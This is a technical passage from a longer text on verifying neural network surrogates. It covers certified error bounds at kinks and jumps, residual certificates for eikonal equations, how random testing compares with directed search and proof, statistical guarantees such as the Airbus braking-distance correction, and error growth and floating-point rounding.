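| Smooth, second derivative at most 2 | [−h, h] | h² | 0.1 |
| Absolute value of x | [−h, h] | h | 0.01 |
| √x, using the tangent at the centre | [0, h] | 0.35√h | 0.0008 |
| √x, using only that it never decreases | [0, h] | √h | 0.0001 |
| Jump of size 1 | any box that contains the jump | at least 1 | none |

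Mathiesen and colleagues tested their method on two systems without a Lipschitz constant. One contains √x on [0, 1], and the other contains (x²)^(1/3) on [−1, 1], which has a cusp at zero where the slope is infinite on both sides. Their theorem on Taylor enclosures assumes a continuous derivative, which neither function has at zero, but the proof for each box requires only two lines that bound the function from above and below. The second function is monotone and concave on each side of the cusp, so the same reasoning works as for √x. The method also narrows the enclosure of a monotone function using its values at the ends of the box. A box centred exactly at the cusp would have no tangent at its centre, but splitting the box at zero avoids this.

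In the benchmark results given earlier, the method certified both systems faster than it certified the Van der Pol oscillator, whose equations are polynomials. So an infinite slope doesn't necessarily make a system hard to verify.

These benchmarks are easy because the slope is infinite at only one value of one input. Repeatedly halving the interval next to zero gives the boxes [0.5, 1], [0.25, 0.5] and so on down to [0, 1/256]. On each of these nine boxes, the enclosure of √x is narrower than the benchmark's tolerance of 0.03, although the network may need further splits. If the slope were infinite along a slanted surface in several dimensions, the number of small boxes would grow even faster than for a kink.

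The infinite slope of √x at 0 also limits how closely a network can fit it. If the network's slope never exceeds K, its worst-case error is at least 1/(8K). This is because √x rises by 1/(4K) more than the network can between 0 and 1/(4K²), so the network must be off by at least half that amount at one of the two points. A tolerance of 0.03 therefore requires a slope of at least 4.2 somewhere, and holding the network's Lipschitz constant below that to get tighter bounds would make the tolerance impossible to reach.

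### Jumps

If a function f has a jump of size J, any continuous network N that approximates it has a worst-case error of at least J/2. Suppose f approaches a from the left of a point c and a + J from the right. Because N is continuous, its output approaches N(c) from both sides, so the errors approach |N(c) − a| and |N(c) − a − J|. These add up to at least J, so at least one of them is J/2 or more.

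The worst-case error is therefore at least J/2 for every continuous network, however large or well trained. *Learning Sub-Patterns in Piecewise Continuous Functions* (Kratsios and Zamanlooy, 2020) states the same limit for networks with any continuous activation function, and notes that the average error can still be made small.

For example, let f be 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it. A network with two ReLU units can match f exactly except on a ramp from 0.5 − w to 0.5 + w. Its worst-case error is 1/2 however small w is, while its mean squared error on [0, 1] is w/6.

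Training on mean squared error favours ever steeper ramps here, since a steeper ramp always has a smaller error. This can happen even when the true function is continuous. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (Kassing, 2026) constructs a continuous function for which a small network with two hidden layers has no best set of weights. The error keeps falling as the network gets closer to a function with a jump, which no network can equal. Training could then make the weights and the network's Lipschitz constant grow without limit.

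Jumps are common when f is the answer to a non-convex optimisation problem, even if all the formulas in the problem are smooth. Suppose a controller picks the action u that minimises

(u² − 1)² − xu.

The best action jumps from −1 to 1 as x increases through 0, so every continuous surrogate has an error of at least 1 near x = 0. If the surrogate is accurate away from zero, it must also output u = 0 for some x in between. The objective function is 1 there, while its minimum is close to 0. A vehicle that can pass an obstacle on the left or right has the same problem, because averaging the two actions may steer it straight at the obstacle.

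The lowest cost as a function of x is approximately −|x| near x = 0, so it has only a kink there. A network that predicts the cost can therefore have a small certified error, even though a network that predicts the action can't.

### Working around a jump

One option is to certify only part of the domain. Mathiesen and colleagues prove their bound box by box, so a counterexample in one box doesn't invalidate the proofs for the others. They also note that the tolerance could vary by box, which would allow a larger error near a kink or a jump.

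One test of partial certification used a network that predicts 50 successive states of a system with two variables. With a tolerance of 0.1, the method certified 99.03% of the domain in 163 seconds. It found 29 counterexamples, all from two inputs that each led to errors at several time steps. Both inputs were near a corner of the domain, where training data are often sparse. This system has no jump, but the procedure would be the same for a system with one.

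A certified share of 99% is a share of volume, and a controlled system may spend much of its time in the remaining 1%. The network may therefore be accurate less than 99% of the time. A safety proof that treats the network's error as a bounded disturbance must also show that the system never enters the uncertified region.

If the location of a jump of size J is known, one can exclude a narrow band around it and certify the rest. A narrower band requires a steeper network. To keep the error within ε on both sides of a band of width b, the network has to change by at least J − 2ε across the band, so its slope there must reach at least (J − 2ε)/b. With J = 1, ε = 0.05 and b = 0.02, the slope must reach at least 45.

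Inputs inside the band can go to the original solver, but those solver runs soon take up most of the computing time. If 2% of the concentration surrogate's inputs went to its solver, the average speed-up would fall from about 100,000 times to about 50.

Another option is to use a separate network on each side of the jump. *A Discontinuity Capturing Shallow Neural Network for Elliptic Interface Problems* (2021) does much the same with a single network by adding an input that indicates the side. In its test, the true function is sin(2πx) below x = 0.5 and cos(2πx) above it. A network with five hidden units and 100 training points had a maximum measured error of about 10⁻⁷. An ordinary network would have a maximum error of at least 0.5, because the function jumps by 1. To certify a network with the extra input, one can fix that input at each of its two values and verify each side as a separate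 smooth problem.

Kratsios and Zamanlooy address the case where the boundary between regions is unknown. They train a separate network for each region and a classifier to choose the region, then combine them with a discontinuous unit after training. The resulting model has a jump, but it may be slightly misplaced. At an input that the classifier assigns to the wrong region, the error is about J, worse than the J/2 of the best continuous network. A small worst-case error therefore requires either the exact boundary or an excluded band wide enough to contain every input the classifier could misassign.

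One can also bound the average error instead of the worst-case error. Scarabosio reviews a theorem about piecewise smooth functions, including ones with jumps. If the pieces and the surfaces between them have smoothness β, which is roughly the number of derivatives they have, then a ReLU network whose number of weights is proportional to ε^(−2(d−1)/β) can approximate the function with a root-mean-square error of ε. The theorem only shows that such a network exists, but for a given network one could compute a certified integral of the squared error on each side of the jump. That would be enough for estimating an average over random inputs, but not for an optimiser.

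### Residuals at a kink

For differential equations, even a kink can make a certificate useless. Consider

|u′| = 1 on [−1, 1], with u(−1) = u(1) = 0.

This is a one-dimensional eikonal equation, which prescribes how steep a function is but not whether it rises or falls. The solution that matters in applications is the distance to the nearest boundary point, 1 − |x|, which has a kink at 0.

Let v be a smooth network with v(−1) = v(1) = 0. By Rolle's theorem, a differentiable function with equal values at two points has a slope of zero somewhere between them. At that point the residual |v′| − 1 is −1. Every smooth approximation therefore has a residual of size 1 somewhere, even if its error is tiny. For example,

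v(x) = √(1 + δ²) − √(x² + δ²)

is never further than δ from the true solution, but its residual at x = 0 is −1 however small δ is. Missing the boundary values slightly doesn't help much. If each is wrong by at most η, the residual still has a size of at least 1 − η somewhere.

Sampling the residual has the opposite problem, because it can make a wrong solution look right. The function |x| − 1 also has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its kink, and so does a zigzag with a thousand tiny teeth that never rises far above zero. A smooth network can round off these kinks over intervals so narrow that random samples almost never land in them. The certified maximum of the residual would be about 1 whether the network approximates the right solution or a wrong one, while a sampled average could be close to 0 in both cases.

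The theory of viscosity solutions selects the right function by restricting the slopes of smooth curves that touch it at a kink. For this equation, the slope at the point of contact must have absolute value at most 1 if the curve touches from above, and at least 1 if it touches from below. At the peak of 1 − |x|, curves can touch only from above, with slopes from −1 to 1, so the rule holds. At the valley of |x| − 1, a horizontal line can touch from below, and its slope of 0 breaks the rule.

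Training does find wrong solutions in practice. In *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which a pursuer chases a slightly slower evader in a space that wraps around at its edges. The value function is the time until capture, up to a time limit, and has a known exact formula. They trained four kinds of network ten times each in one, two and four dimensions. The table shows median results in four dimensions.

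| How the network receives the position | Validation loss | States within 5% of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| As sines and cosines | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 16% |
| As coordinates, with a penalty for mismatches at the edges | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 69% |
| As several wrapped copies, taking the smallest output | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |
| As coordinates plus the distance between the players | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |

The networks with sines and cosines converged to a wrong, folded solution in all 30 runs across the three settings. In four dimensions, they had a lower loss than the networks with the edge penalty, although they were wrong at far more states. This comparison is approximate because the loss with the penalty includes an extra term. Each false fold violates the equation only in a thin layer, and training can reduce the loss by making the layer thinner instead of removing the fold.

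### What this means for learned reachable sets

The error bound of Solanki and colleagues, ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) for a residual of at most ε₂, remains sound when the true value function has kinks. A smooth network that converges to a folded solution has a large residual in the folds, and a verifier that covers the whole domain will detect it. But an accurate smooth network may have an equally large residual at a real kink, so more training can't make its certified bound tight.

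In the pursuit game, the error bound can be larger than any value the function takes. In one dimension, the true capture time peaks when the players are furthest apart, with the evader exactly halfway around the circle, and it never exceeds 4.6. An accurate smooth network must round off this peak, so its residual there is close to 1. Over the game's longest horizon of 8, a bound of the form ε₂(T − t) would then be about 8.

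Rounding a kink produces slopes that are weighted averages of the slopes on its two sides. The kink is harmless if these averages also satisfy the equation, because the residual then stays small. For |u′| = 1, the slopes 1 and −1 average to 0, which does not satisfy the equation. Jimenez and colleagues show that the pursuit game also has a kink where the time limit starts to matter, and that a network can smooth it without any residual. Whether a learned reachable set can have a tight certificate therefore depends on which kinds of kink its value function has.

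It isn't clear whether kinks limited the double-integrator test of Solanki and colleagues, since their network may simply have been too small.

### Certificates that allow for kinks

Generalised derivatives are only a partial remedy. The Clarke derivative of a function at a kink is the set of all slopes between those on its two sides, so for |x| at 0 it is the interval [−1, 1]. It can bound how much a function changes over a box, but the resulting enclosure still shrinks only in proportion to h. It also can't be used to select the right solution of a differential equation. For example, 1 − |x| and |x| − 1 have the same Clarke derivative at 0, so they pass or fail together there, whether the equation must hold for every slope in the set or only for one.

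A network that can form the right kind of kink does better. The minimum of several smooth functions can have sharp peaks but not sharp valleys. For example, 1 − |x| is the minimum of 1 − x and 1 + x, which both have zero residual. In the pursuit game, the equation is convex in the slope of the value function, so the minimum satisfies the viscosity conditions to within ε₂ if each smooth piece has a residual of at most ε₂ wherever it is the smallest. The usual error bound then applies. The third network in the table has this form. It gave the right solution in 27 of 30 runs, and in the other three it used the wrong copy of the pursuer in part of the domain.

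Another remedy is to change the equation slightly. Adding a small amount of diffusion ν gives

|u′| − νu″ = 1.

Its solution is smooth and differs from 1 − |x| by at most ν. If a network has the right boundary values and its residual in the new equation is at most ρ < 1, its error is at most ρ + ν. A network can now have a small residual everywhere, so the certificate can be tight. However, the second derivative at the peak is −1/ν, so a smaller ν makes the residual harder to bound. *A Unit-Gradient Neural Variational Method for Anisotropic Eikonal Equations* (2026) also uses a diffusion term to select the right solution, but for training rather than certification.

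Bokanowski, Esteve-Yagüe and Tsai (2026), in *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations*, replace derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points. For |u′| = 1 with grid spacing s, one can use the residual

max(u(x) − u(x − s), u(x) − u(x + s))/s − 1,

which measures the steepest descent from each point. It is zero at the peak of 1 − |x| and −2 at the valley of |x| − 1, so it distinguishes the two. For the smooth function v above, with δ = 0.001 and s = 0.1, the residual at the peak is only −0.01 instead of −1.

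This residual also bounds the error. Suppose its absolute value is at most r < 1 at every interior grid point, and the boundary values are zero. Then no step between neighbouring points rises by more than (1 + r)s, so the value at a point is at most (1 + r) times its distance to the boundary. Each interior point also has a neighbour whose value is lower by at least (1 − r)s. Moving repeatedly to such a neighbour must eventually reach the boundary, so the value is at least (1 − r) times the distance. The error at the grid points is therefore at most r. In the example, this bound is 0.01, while the true error is at most 0.001.

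Bokanowski and colleagues prove error bounds with explicit constants for a broad class of such schemes. These bounds compare the network with the solution of the difference equations, so a complete certificate must also account for the difference between that solution and the true one, and cover the inputs between grid points. Their examples have up to eight dimensions, and an eight-dimensional grid with 20 points per axis has 25.6 billion points. Training can use a sample of these points, but a proof has to bound the residual at all of them.

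When no proof is feasible, one can still test for false folds. Jimenez and colleagues compute V(y + k) − 2V(y) + V(y − k) for small steps k. This quantity is negative at a peak, and on a smooth part it is at most proportional to the square of the step's length. At a valley, which is the false kind of fold, it is positive and proportional to the length itself, which is much larger. The test needs only evaluations of the network, and it identified the folded solutions without using the true value function. However, it checks only a finite number of points and relies on the equation being convex in the slope. In a general game between a controller and a disturbance, the equation may be neither convex nor concave, and then no one-sided rule of this kind separates true kinks from false ones.

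## How do proved bounds compare with testing?

Most surrogates are deployed on the basis of tests, which compare N(x) with f(x) at a finite number of inputs. Without further assumptions about f, tests cannot bound the worst-case error, because the error could be large at inputs that were not tested. Random tests support a different guarantee, which limits the share of inputs that can have a large error.

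### What random tests establish

Suppose that a share p of all inputs have an error above the tolerance, and that an engineer tests N inputs chosen independently at random. The probability that every test passes is

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN),

which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. If all N tests pass, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/N. A thousand tests without a failure limit the failing share to 0.3%, and a million limit it to three millionths.

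This rule holds for any number of inputs, any network and any true function. But it doesn't limit how large the error can be at untested points. If a failing region fills a millionth of the domain, 10,000 random tests miss it with probability 0.99, and a million miss it with probability 0.37. Finding it with 95% probability takes three million tests, or about 42 days with the concentration solver described earlier. Knowing something about the function can help more than running extra tests. If the error had no kinks between samples and a second derivative of at most 2, a regular grid of 1.2 million runs would prove a bound with a slack of 0.001.

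The rule also works without a tolerance. With 95% confidence, at most 3/N of all inputs have an error above the largest found in N random tests. Nuclear safety analysts often use N = 59, as Roy, Yoo and colleagues explain in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error* (2026). Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, the largest of 59 random results is above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.

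For a smooth error with one input, the largest error found in 59 random tests is close to the worst case. In the running example, with f(x) = x² and the two-unit network, the error is within t of its maximum of 0.0625 on a fraction 4√t of the domain. The largest error in those tests is therefore at least 0.0623 with 95% probability.

Statistical conclusions from testing depend on two conditions. The inputs in use must follow the same distribution as the test inputs. This condition fails if an optimiser steers towards inputs where the surrogate's predictions are too favourable. The tests must also be fresh. If a developer adds the failed tests to the training data and then repeats the same tests, a clean result is only weak evidence of accuracy on other inputs.

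### Three networks that looked accurate

Testing with too few samples can miss large residuals. For the diffusion–sorption equation, Eiras and colleagues first estimated their network's largest squared residual from 10,000 random samples and got 0.0011. With a million samples they got 21.09, close to their certified bound of 21.34. The estimate of the residual itself therefore rose from 0.033 to 4.59, a factor of about 140.

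After 10,000 samples, the 3/N rule would have given an upper bound of 0.03% on the share of the domain with a residual above 0.033, which is compatible with a residual of 4.59 in a small region. A region covering a hundred-thousandth of the domain would explain both estimates, since 10,000 samples miss it nine times out of ten and a million almost always hit it.

Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to a million raised the largest residual found by less than 3% for the Schrödinger and Allen–Cahn networks. For the Burgers' equation network, it rose almost fourfold, from 0.035 to 0.134. A tester could not have known from the first 10,000 samples which of the four networks needed more.

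The average error can be small even when some of the samples have large errors. The trajectory network that Mathiesen and colleagues verified, described earlier, had a mean squared error of 0.002 but 29 known violations of the tolerance 0.1. Since the square of 0.1 is 0.01, that average allows up to 20% of the predictions to break the tolerance. The proof certified 99.03% of the domain, so it limited how common large errors could be more tightly than the average did. If the whole uncertified 0.97% were bad, about 300 random tests would probably have found a violation, provided that the tester looked at individual errors. If the bad region is much smaller, it would have taken many more.

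Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 random samples of the one-variable function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its average error was 0.0028, and its worst-case error was 0.19, 68 times as large. In one dimension, testing on a fine grid easily finds such an error, but a tester who reports only the average would still miss it.

### Directed search

Tests become much more effective if each one uses the results of earlier ones. A gradient attack does this as follows:

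1. Start from a random input.
2. Compute how the error changes with each input variable.
3. Move each variable by a fixed step in the direction that increases the error, without leaving the domain.
4. Repeat, then restart from other inputs and keep the largest error.

In the running example, a search that starts at x = 0.1 and moves in steps of 0.05 reaches the worst input, 0.25, in three steps. If f is a simulator that doesn't provide derivatives, one can use a method such as differential evolution, which keeps a population of inputs, makes new ones by adding differences between existing members, and retains those with larger errors. Bemporad's global search, described earlier, also needs only function values.

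A search can miss a narrow spike in the error if error values elsewhere don't indicate it. But any error it finds is real, so the largest one is a lower bound on the worst-case error. A certified bound is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two. For the diffusion–sorption network, random samples and the certificate place the largest residual between 4.59 and 4.62, so further work on either bound would gain almost nothing. For Burgers' equation, the range is 0.134 to 0.321. The samples may have missed larger residuals, the certificate may be loose, or both, and only more searching or further splitting of the input domain can show which.

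### Search and proof on a simulated optical network

Roy and colleagues measured how far random testing can fall short of a search for large errors. They studied neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input, such as the permeability of the ground, and predict the solution of a differential equation. In their design, which they simulated but did not build, light passing through lenses and masks does part of the computation. Each device has 32 physical properties, such as focus and alignment, that may vary within a tolerance. They asked how large the average prediction error could become for a device that meets its specification, so the domain is the set of permitted devices.

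For all 120 trained models, the search found a permitted device with a larger error than any of 1,000 random devices. Its error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest random error. Because the search used 16,256 evaluations, Roy and colleagues gave random sampling the same number for 24 of the models. The error the search found was still 1.21 to 2.26 times the largest random error. For four models, they tested up to 100,000 random devices, and none had an error as large as the one the search found.

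A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that each of D properties varies between −1 and 1 and adds its value to the error. The worst device has every property at 1, so its error is D above the average. In a random device most of the contributions cancel. The standard deviation is √(D/3), and the largest of N random errors is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. The worst device's excess is therefore larger by a factor of

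√(3D / (2 ln N)).

With D = 32, the formula gives 3.0 for 200 random devices, 2.6 for 1,000 and still 1.9 for a million. Roy and colleagues offer it only as intuition, because real errors don't simply add together.

Testing extreme devices isn't a reliable substitute for searching. A box with 32 dimensions has 4.3 billion corners, and testing random corners found an error within 10% of the one found by searching in only 8 of 24 models. In six models the study examined closely, the worst device had the least blur between pixels and almost perfect alignment, so an engineer who tested only the most degraded devices would have missed it. These models were trained on imperfect devices and may have adapted to the imperfections.

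The difference can change a decision. For 11 models of a heat exchanger, none of the 1,000 random devices had an error above 1% in the mean pressure, but a search aimed at that quantity found one that did. Such devices are rare if every permitted device is equally likely. The tolerances did not come from measured hardware, so it is unknown whether a real factory would produce them.

Roy and colleagues also computed a certified upper bound for two models, with ten test inputs each. They used Taylor expansions with bounded remainders over the device properties.

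| Size of the variations, as a share of the full tolerance | Certified bound divided by the largest error found |
|---|---|
| up to 0.005 | 1.01–1.09 |
| 0.01 | 2.03–2.46 |
| 1 | 600–850 million |

For variations of up to half a percent of the tolerance, search and proof together determine the worst case to within 9%, apart from rounding errors, which the bound does not account for. At the full tolerance, the proved bound is useless and only the search result is informative. The true worst case could be higher than that result by an unknown amount.

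### Guarantees that allow rare failures

When a proof for every input is out of reach, a probabilistic guarantee can cover nearly all of them.

Airbus developed a test-based correction for a neural network that estimates braking distance during landing. The network would replace a reference model that is too computationally heavy to run on board. Over-estimating the distance is safe, but under-estimating it could send an aircraft off the end of the runway. Ordinary training produced a network that under-estimated the distance in about 55% of test cases. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes the correction, which compares the network with the reference model on 181,000 random calibration inputs, finds the largest under-estimate, and adds that amount to every future prediction.

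The calibration data determine the shift, so the shifted network's success on those same data proves nothing by itself. Ducoffe uses a theorem that holds for all possible shifts at once. It guarantees that the shifted network under-estimates at most 0.04% of inputs, with a one-in-a-billion chance that misleading calibration data make this false. For this particular shift, the argument behind the 59-run rule also works and gives a limit of about 0.011% at the same risk.

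The guarantee reduces accuracy. The mean squared error rose from 5.3 to 94, even though training had included an estimate of the shift in the loss. Without that estimate, it rose to as much as 142.

A limit on the overall share of under-estimates also permits a much higher share in a small part of the domain. If landings on short, wet runways made up 1% of the calibration inputs, the network could under-estimate 4% of those landings. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities require a domain larger than the real operating conditions. The real conditions could then be a small part of the distribution the guarantee covers.

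A proof for every input was also possible, because braking distance increases with quantities such as speed. Suppose that neither f nor N ever decreases when an input rises. Divide the domain into cells, and let a and b be the lowest and highest corners of one cell. If N(a) ≥ f(b), then every x in the cell satisfies

N(x) ≥ N(a) ≥ f(b) ≥ f(x).

One run of the reference model per cell is therefore enough, but the network has to overestimate heavily. For x² with two cells, the network's output at x = 0.5 must be at least 1, although the true value is 0.25. On an industrial dataset, a network with this guarantee had a root-mean-square error of 445.7, compared with 3.3 for an ordinarily trained network. Finer cells reduce the overestimate, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

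Conformal prediction uses calibration data in a similar way but gives a different guarantee. With 19 calibration errors and one new input from the same distribution, each of the 20 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error is no larger than the largest calibration error with probability at least 95%. In general, with n calibration errors ranked from smallest to largest, the error of rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, is a limit that the next error stays within with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is an average over all possible calibration sets. An unlucky set of 19 could give a limit that holds for far fewer than 95% of inputs. It takes 59 samples to be 95% confident that the limit holds for at least 95% of inputs.

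The same kind of statistics can certify learned reachable sets. As the previous section explained, a bound based on the residual can become useless where the value function has a kink. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) avoids the residual and simulates the system instead. The method draws random starting states from the set that the network classifies as safe and simulates each one under the network's own controller. If any of them reaches the unsafe set, the method raises the network value that a state needs to count as safe, until all the failures are excluded. It then draws new states from the smaller set and stops when none of them fails. If each round uses at least

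(2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

states, then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the final set is really unsafe.

In an example with a car that must avoid an obstacle, Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 states per round. They had deliberately trained the network for less than a tenth of the usual time, and the method still finished in four rounds. The required number of states doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so they could also apply the method to rocket landing and to collision avoidance between several vehicles. The certificate of Solanki and colleagues covers every state, but their test system had only two state variables.

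A verifier can also use sampling internally. The tightness of CROWN's bounds depends on its limits on the inputs of the hidden units. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli's PT-LiRPA (*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, 2025) replaces these limits with the smallest and largest values found among random samples. Sampling the network takes little compute because it doesn't involve running the true function.

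In a toy network with two inputs, the exact output range is −33 to 18.9. CROWN gives −42 to 24.3, and with sampled limits it gives −34.4 to 24.2. The sampled version's bounds are guaranteed, with 99% confidence, to hold on at least 99.9% of the input region. To cover the whole region, Marzari and colleagues widen each sampled range by an amount estimated from the gaps between its most extreme values, which assumes that values near the extreme follow a particular type of distribution. This assumption matters, because when they applied the widening directly to the toy network's output, the upper limit came to 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of 18.89. Their experiments used image classifiers and similar benchmarks. Bounding a surrogate's error would also require bounds that enclose the true function.

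| Method | What is random | What one has to assume | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Test inputs | Inputs in use follow the same distribution | All but a small share of inputs |
| Shifted surrogate | Calibration inputs | The same | Under-estimates only, for all but a small share of inputs |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration inputs and the next input | Every ordering of them is equally likely | The next input, with a chosen probability |
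| Scenario bound for reachable sets | Starting states | The simulated dynamics are correct, and the rounds end without a failure | All but a small share of the set |
| PT-LiRPA with sampled limits | Inputs used to bound the hidden units | Nothing about the network's distribution of values | All but a small share of the region |
| PT-LiRPA with widened limits | The same | Extreme values follow a particular type of distribution | The whole region, with high confidence |

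### Attacking first and proving the rest

Engineers can combine search, which can find violations, with proof, which can rule them out. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested this at Airbus on prototype networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. Each network has two hidden layers of 165 units. The networks had to be locally stable, meaning that if every load changes by up to 5%, no predicted stress may change by more than 5%, or by more than 1 unit if the prediction is 10 or less. Airbus had previously checked this by random sampling around each point, which was slow and covered only part of the region around it.

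The new procedure first runs a gradient attack on each of 1,000 test points. It then runs CROWN on the points where the attack fails, and an exact mixed-integer solver on the points CROWN cannot prove. The table shows the results for two networks with different amounts of training.

| Training | Refuted by attack | Proved by CROWN | Proved by exact solver | Total time | Exact solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
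| 2 epochs | 442 | 554 | 4 | 16.6 s | 267 s |
| 500 epochs | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 s | 1,091 s |

For these networks, the exact solver found no violation that the attack, a simple search, had missed, although confirming this required the solver. The proofs were harder for the network with more training, where the last 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds.

A network can be locally stable without being accurate. One that predicted the same stresses for every load would pass, because the requirement doesn't involve the true function. The 1,000 neighbourhoods also cover only a tiny part of the 216-dimensional domain. But the same sequence would work for a surrogate's error if the verifier also had an enclosure of the true function.

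By 2024, aviation regulators had begun to recognise such evidence. Ducoffe and colleagues list a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), its first usable guidance on machine learning, among documents that support using formal methods to show compliance. The guidance also listed local stability as a property to assess when verifying a trained model. A 2023 joint report by EASA and Collins Aerospace demonstrated formal methods on a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components.

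### What testing does better

Testing requires only the ability to run the true function, not a formula for it. For a simulator that nobody can analyse, a certified bound is only as reliable as the assumed limit on the simulator's slope or curvature, while test results don't depend on such an assumption. Testing a surrogate against measurements of the physical system can also catch errors in the simulator itself.

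The number of random tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the network. The 3/N rule is the same for 20 weights as for 100 million, and for two inputs as for two hundred. Proofs over a whole domain become impractical long before networks reach the larger of these sizes. Even where a proof is possible, it can take far longer than testing, as with the diffusion–sorption residual, which took 28 days.

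Statistical evidence is also the right kind of evidence for some uses. An engineer who averages a surrogate's predictions over thousands of random inputs cares little about an error spike that covers a millionth of the domain, unless it is extremely tall. Random tests estimate the average error directly, while a certified worst-case bound could greatly overstate it.

Finally, a test can run the deployed software, while a proof usually concerns the network's weights and an idealised description of its arithmetic. The computer on an aircraft, for example, runs a compiled program, often with a different number format. Ducoffe lists this among the open problems for industry, because verification tools do not guarantee that a proved property still holds once the network is embedded in a device. Tests on the target hardware include the effects of the compiler, number format and surrounding code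 for the inputs tried.

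## What does a proved bound leave uncovered?

A certified bound limits the difference between the surrogate and the true function for a single evaluation. In use, a surrogate may run thousands of times in a row, with each output becoming the next input. The computer running the surrogate rounds almost every number, and the program that produced the proof may have bugs. The true function also only approximates the physical system the user cares about.

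### Errors that build up over a run

Suppose the true function gives a system's rate of change, so the state x follows dx/dt = f(x). A simulation with the surrogate follows dz/dt = N(z) from the same starting state. If L is a Lipschitz constant of N and e is the distance between x and z, then

de/dt ≤ |f(x) − N(x)| + |N(x) − N(z)| ≤ ε + L·e.

The first term is the surrogate's error. The second is there because the two systems have drifted to different states, where even the same function would give different rates. Solving this inequality gives the Grönwall estimate:

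e(t) ≤ (ε/L)(exp(Lt) − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the bound is 0.03 at t = 1, 0.27 at t = 2 and about 2.0 at t = 3. The real error can be this large. For example, if f(x) = 2x + 0.01, N(x) = 2x and both systems start at 0, the distance between them equals the bound at all times. Making ε ten times smaller delays a given error by only about 1.15 units of time.

Some surrogates predict the next state directly instead of the rate of change. The error after k steps is then at most

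ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

For ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 11.6 if L = 1.1, 0.5 if L = 1, and just under 0.1 if L = 0.9. Whether a long simulation is trustworthy can therefore depend more on L than on ε.

The Grönwall estimate is often far larger than the actual error, because a Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function is but not whether it rises or falls. The surrogate N(x) = −2x also has L = 2, but its trajectories move towards each other. The error then obeys de/dt ≤ ε − 2e, so it never exceeds ε/2 = 0.005, however long the simulation runs.

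Feedback can make an unstable system behave this way. Suppose N(x) = 2x is within 0.01 of f, and a controller measures the real state and adds −4x to its rate of change. The real system then follows dx/dt = −2x + d with |d| ≤ 0.01, so it settles to within 0.005 of zero. Certified model predictive control, described earlier, relies on a similar tolerance for errors in the control action. Frequent measurements also shorten the time over which the surrogate must predict. If each prediction starts from a fresh measurement and covers 0.1 units of time, the Grönwall bound for the uncontrolled system is only 0.001.

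In this example, d is the surrogate's error, f(x) − N(x), treated as a bounded disturbance. Mathiesen and colleagues do the same for discrete-time systems. The true trajectory is always among those of the disturbed surrogate, so one can bound it by computing the set of all states the disturbed surrogate can reach. Abate and colleagues designed their neural abstractions for safety checks that use such sets. Reachable sets can account for stability, so they may be much smaller than the Grönwall estimate suggests.

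If no disturbance of the permitted size can drive the surrogate into an unsafe state, the real system is safe. But if some disturbance can, the real system may still be safe, because the surrogate's actual error might never match that disturbance.

These guarantees hold only while the state is in the domain. Suppose the domain is [−1, 1] and the simulated trajectory stays between −0.5 and 0.5. With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the Grönwall bound reaches 0.5 at t = 2.3. The real state cannot leave the domain before then, because it would have to be at least 0.5 from the simulated state to do so. After that, it might be outside the domain, where the surrogate's error has no proved limit, so the error bound of 2.0 at t = 3 is no longer guaranteed.

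The usual remedy is to prove that the system never leaves the region where the bound was proved. With the controller above, the rate of change at x = 1 is at most −2 + 0.01 = −1.99, so the state moves back inwards, as it also does at x = −1. The bound then holds for a run of any length.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Most of the proofs described so far treat every number as exact, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so rounding can change a result by up to 6 parts in 100 million. A 16-bit number has 11, so rounding can change a result by up to 1 part in 2,000.

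The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100 million from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor that adds numbers in parallel may use a different order from one run to the next.

A bound proved for exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs with rounding. In the running example, the two-unit network approximates x² with a worst-case error of exactly 0.0625. At x = 0.75 + 2⁻¹¹, which a 16-bit number can represent, the exact output is 0.62573, but 16-bit arithmetic rounds it up to 0.62598. The true value is 0.56323, so the error is about 0.06274, which exceeds the proved bound. For this network, 16-bit rounding changes the output by at most 2⁻¹², or 0.00024. Adding this to the proved bound gives a bound that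 holds with rounding.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated whether the looseness of a proof makes such corrections unnecessary. The proofs in question certify that small changes to an input don't change a classifier's answer. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the margin is the gap between the highest score and another one. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, no input within a distance r of x can reverse the order of the two scores as long as

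margin at x > L·r.

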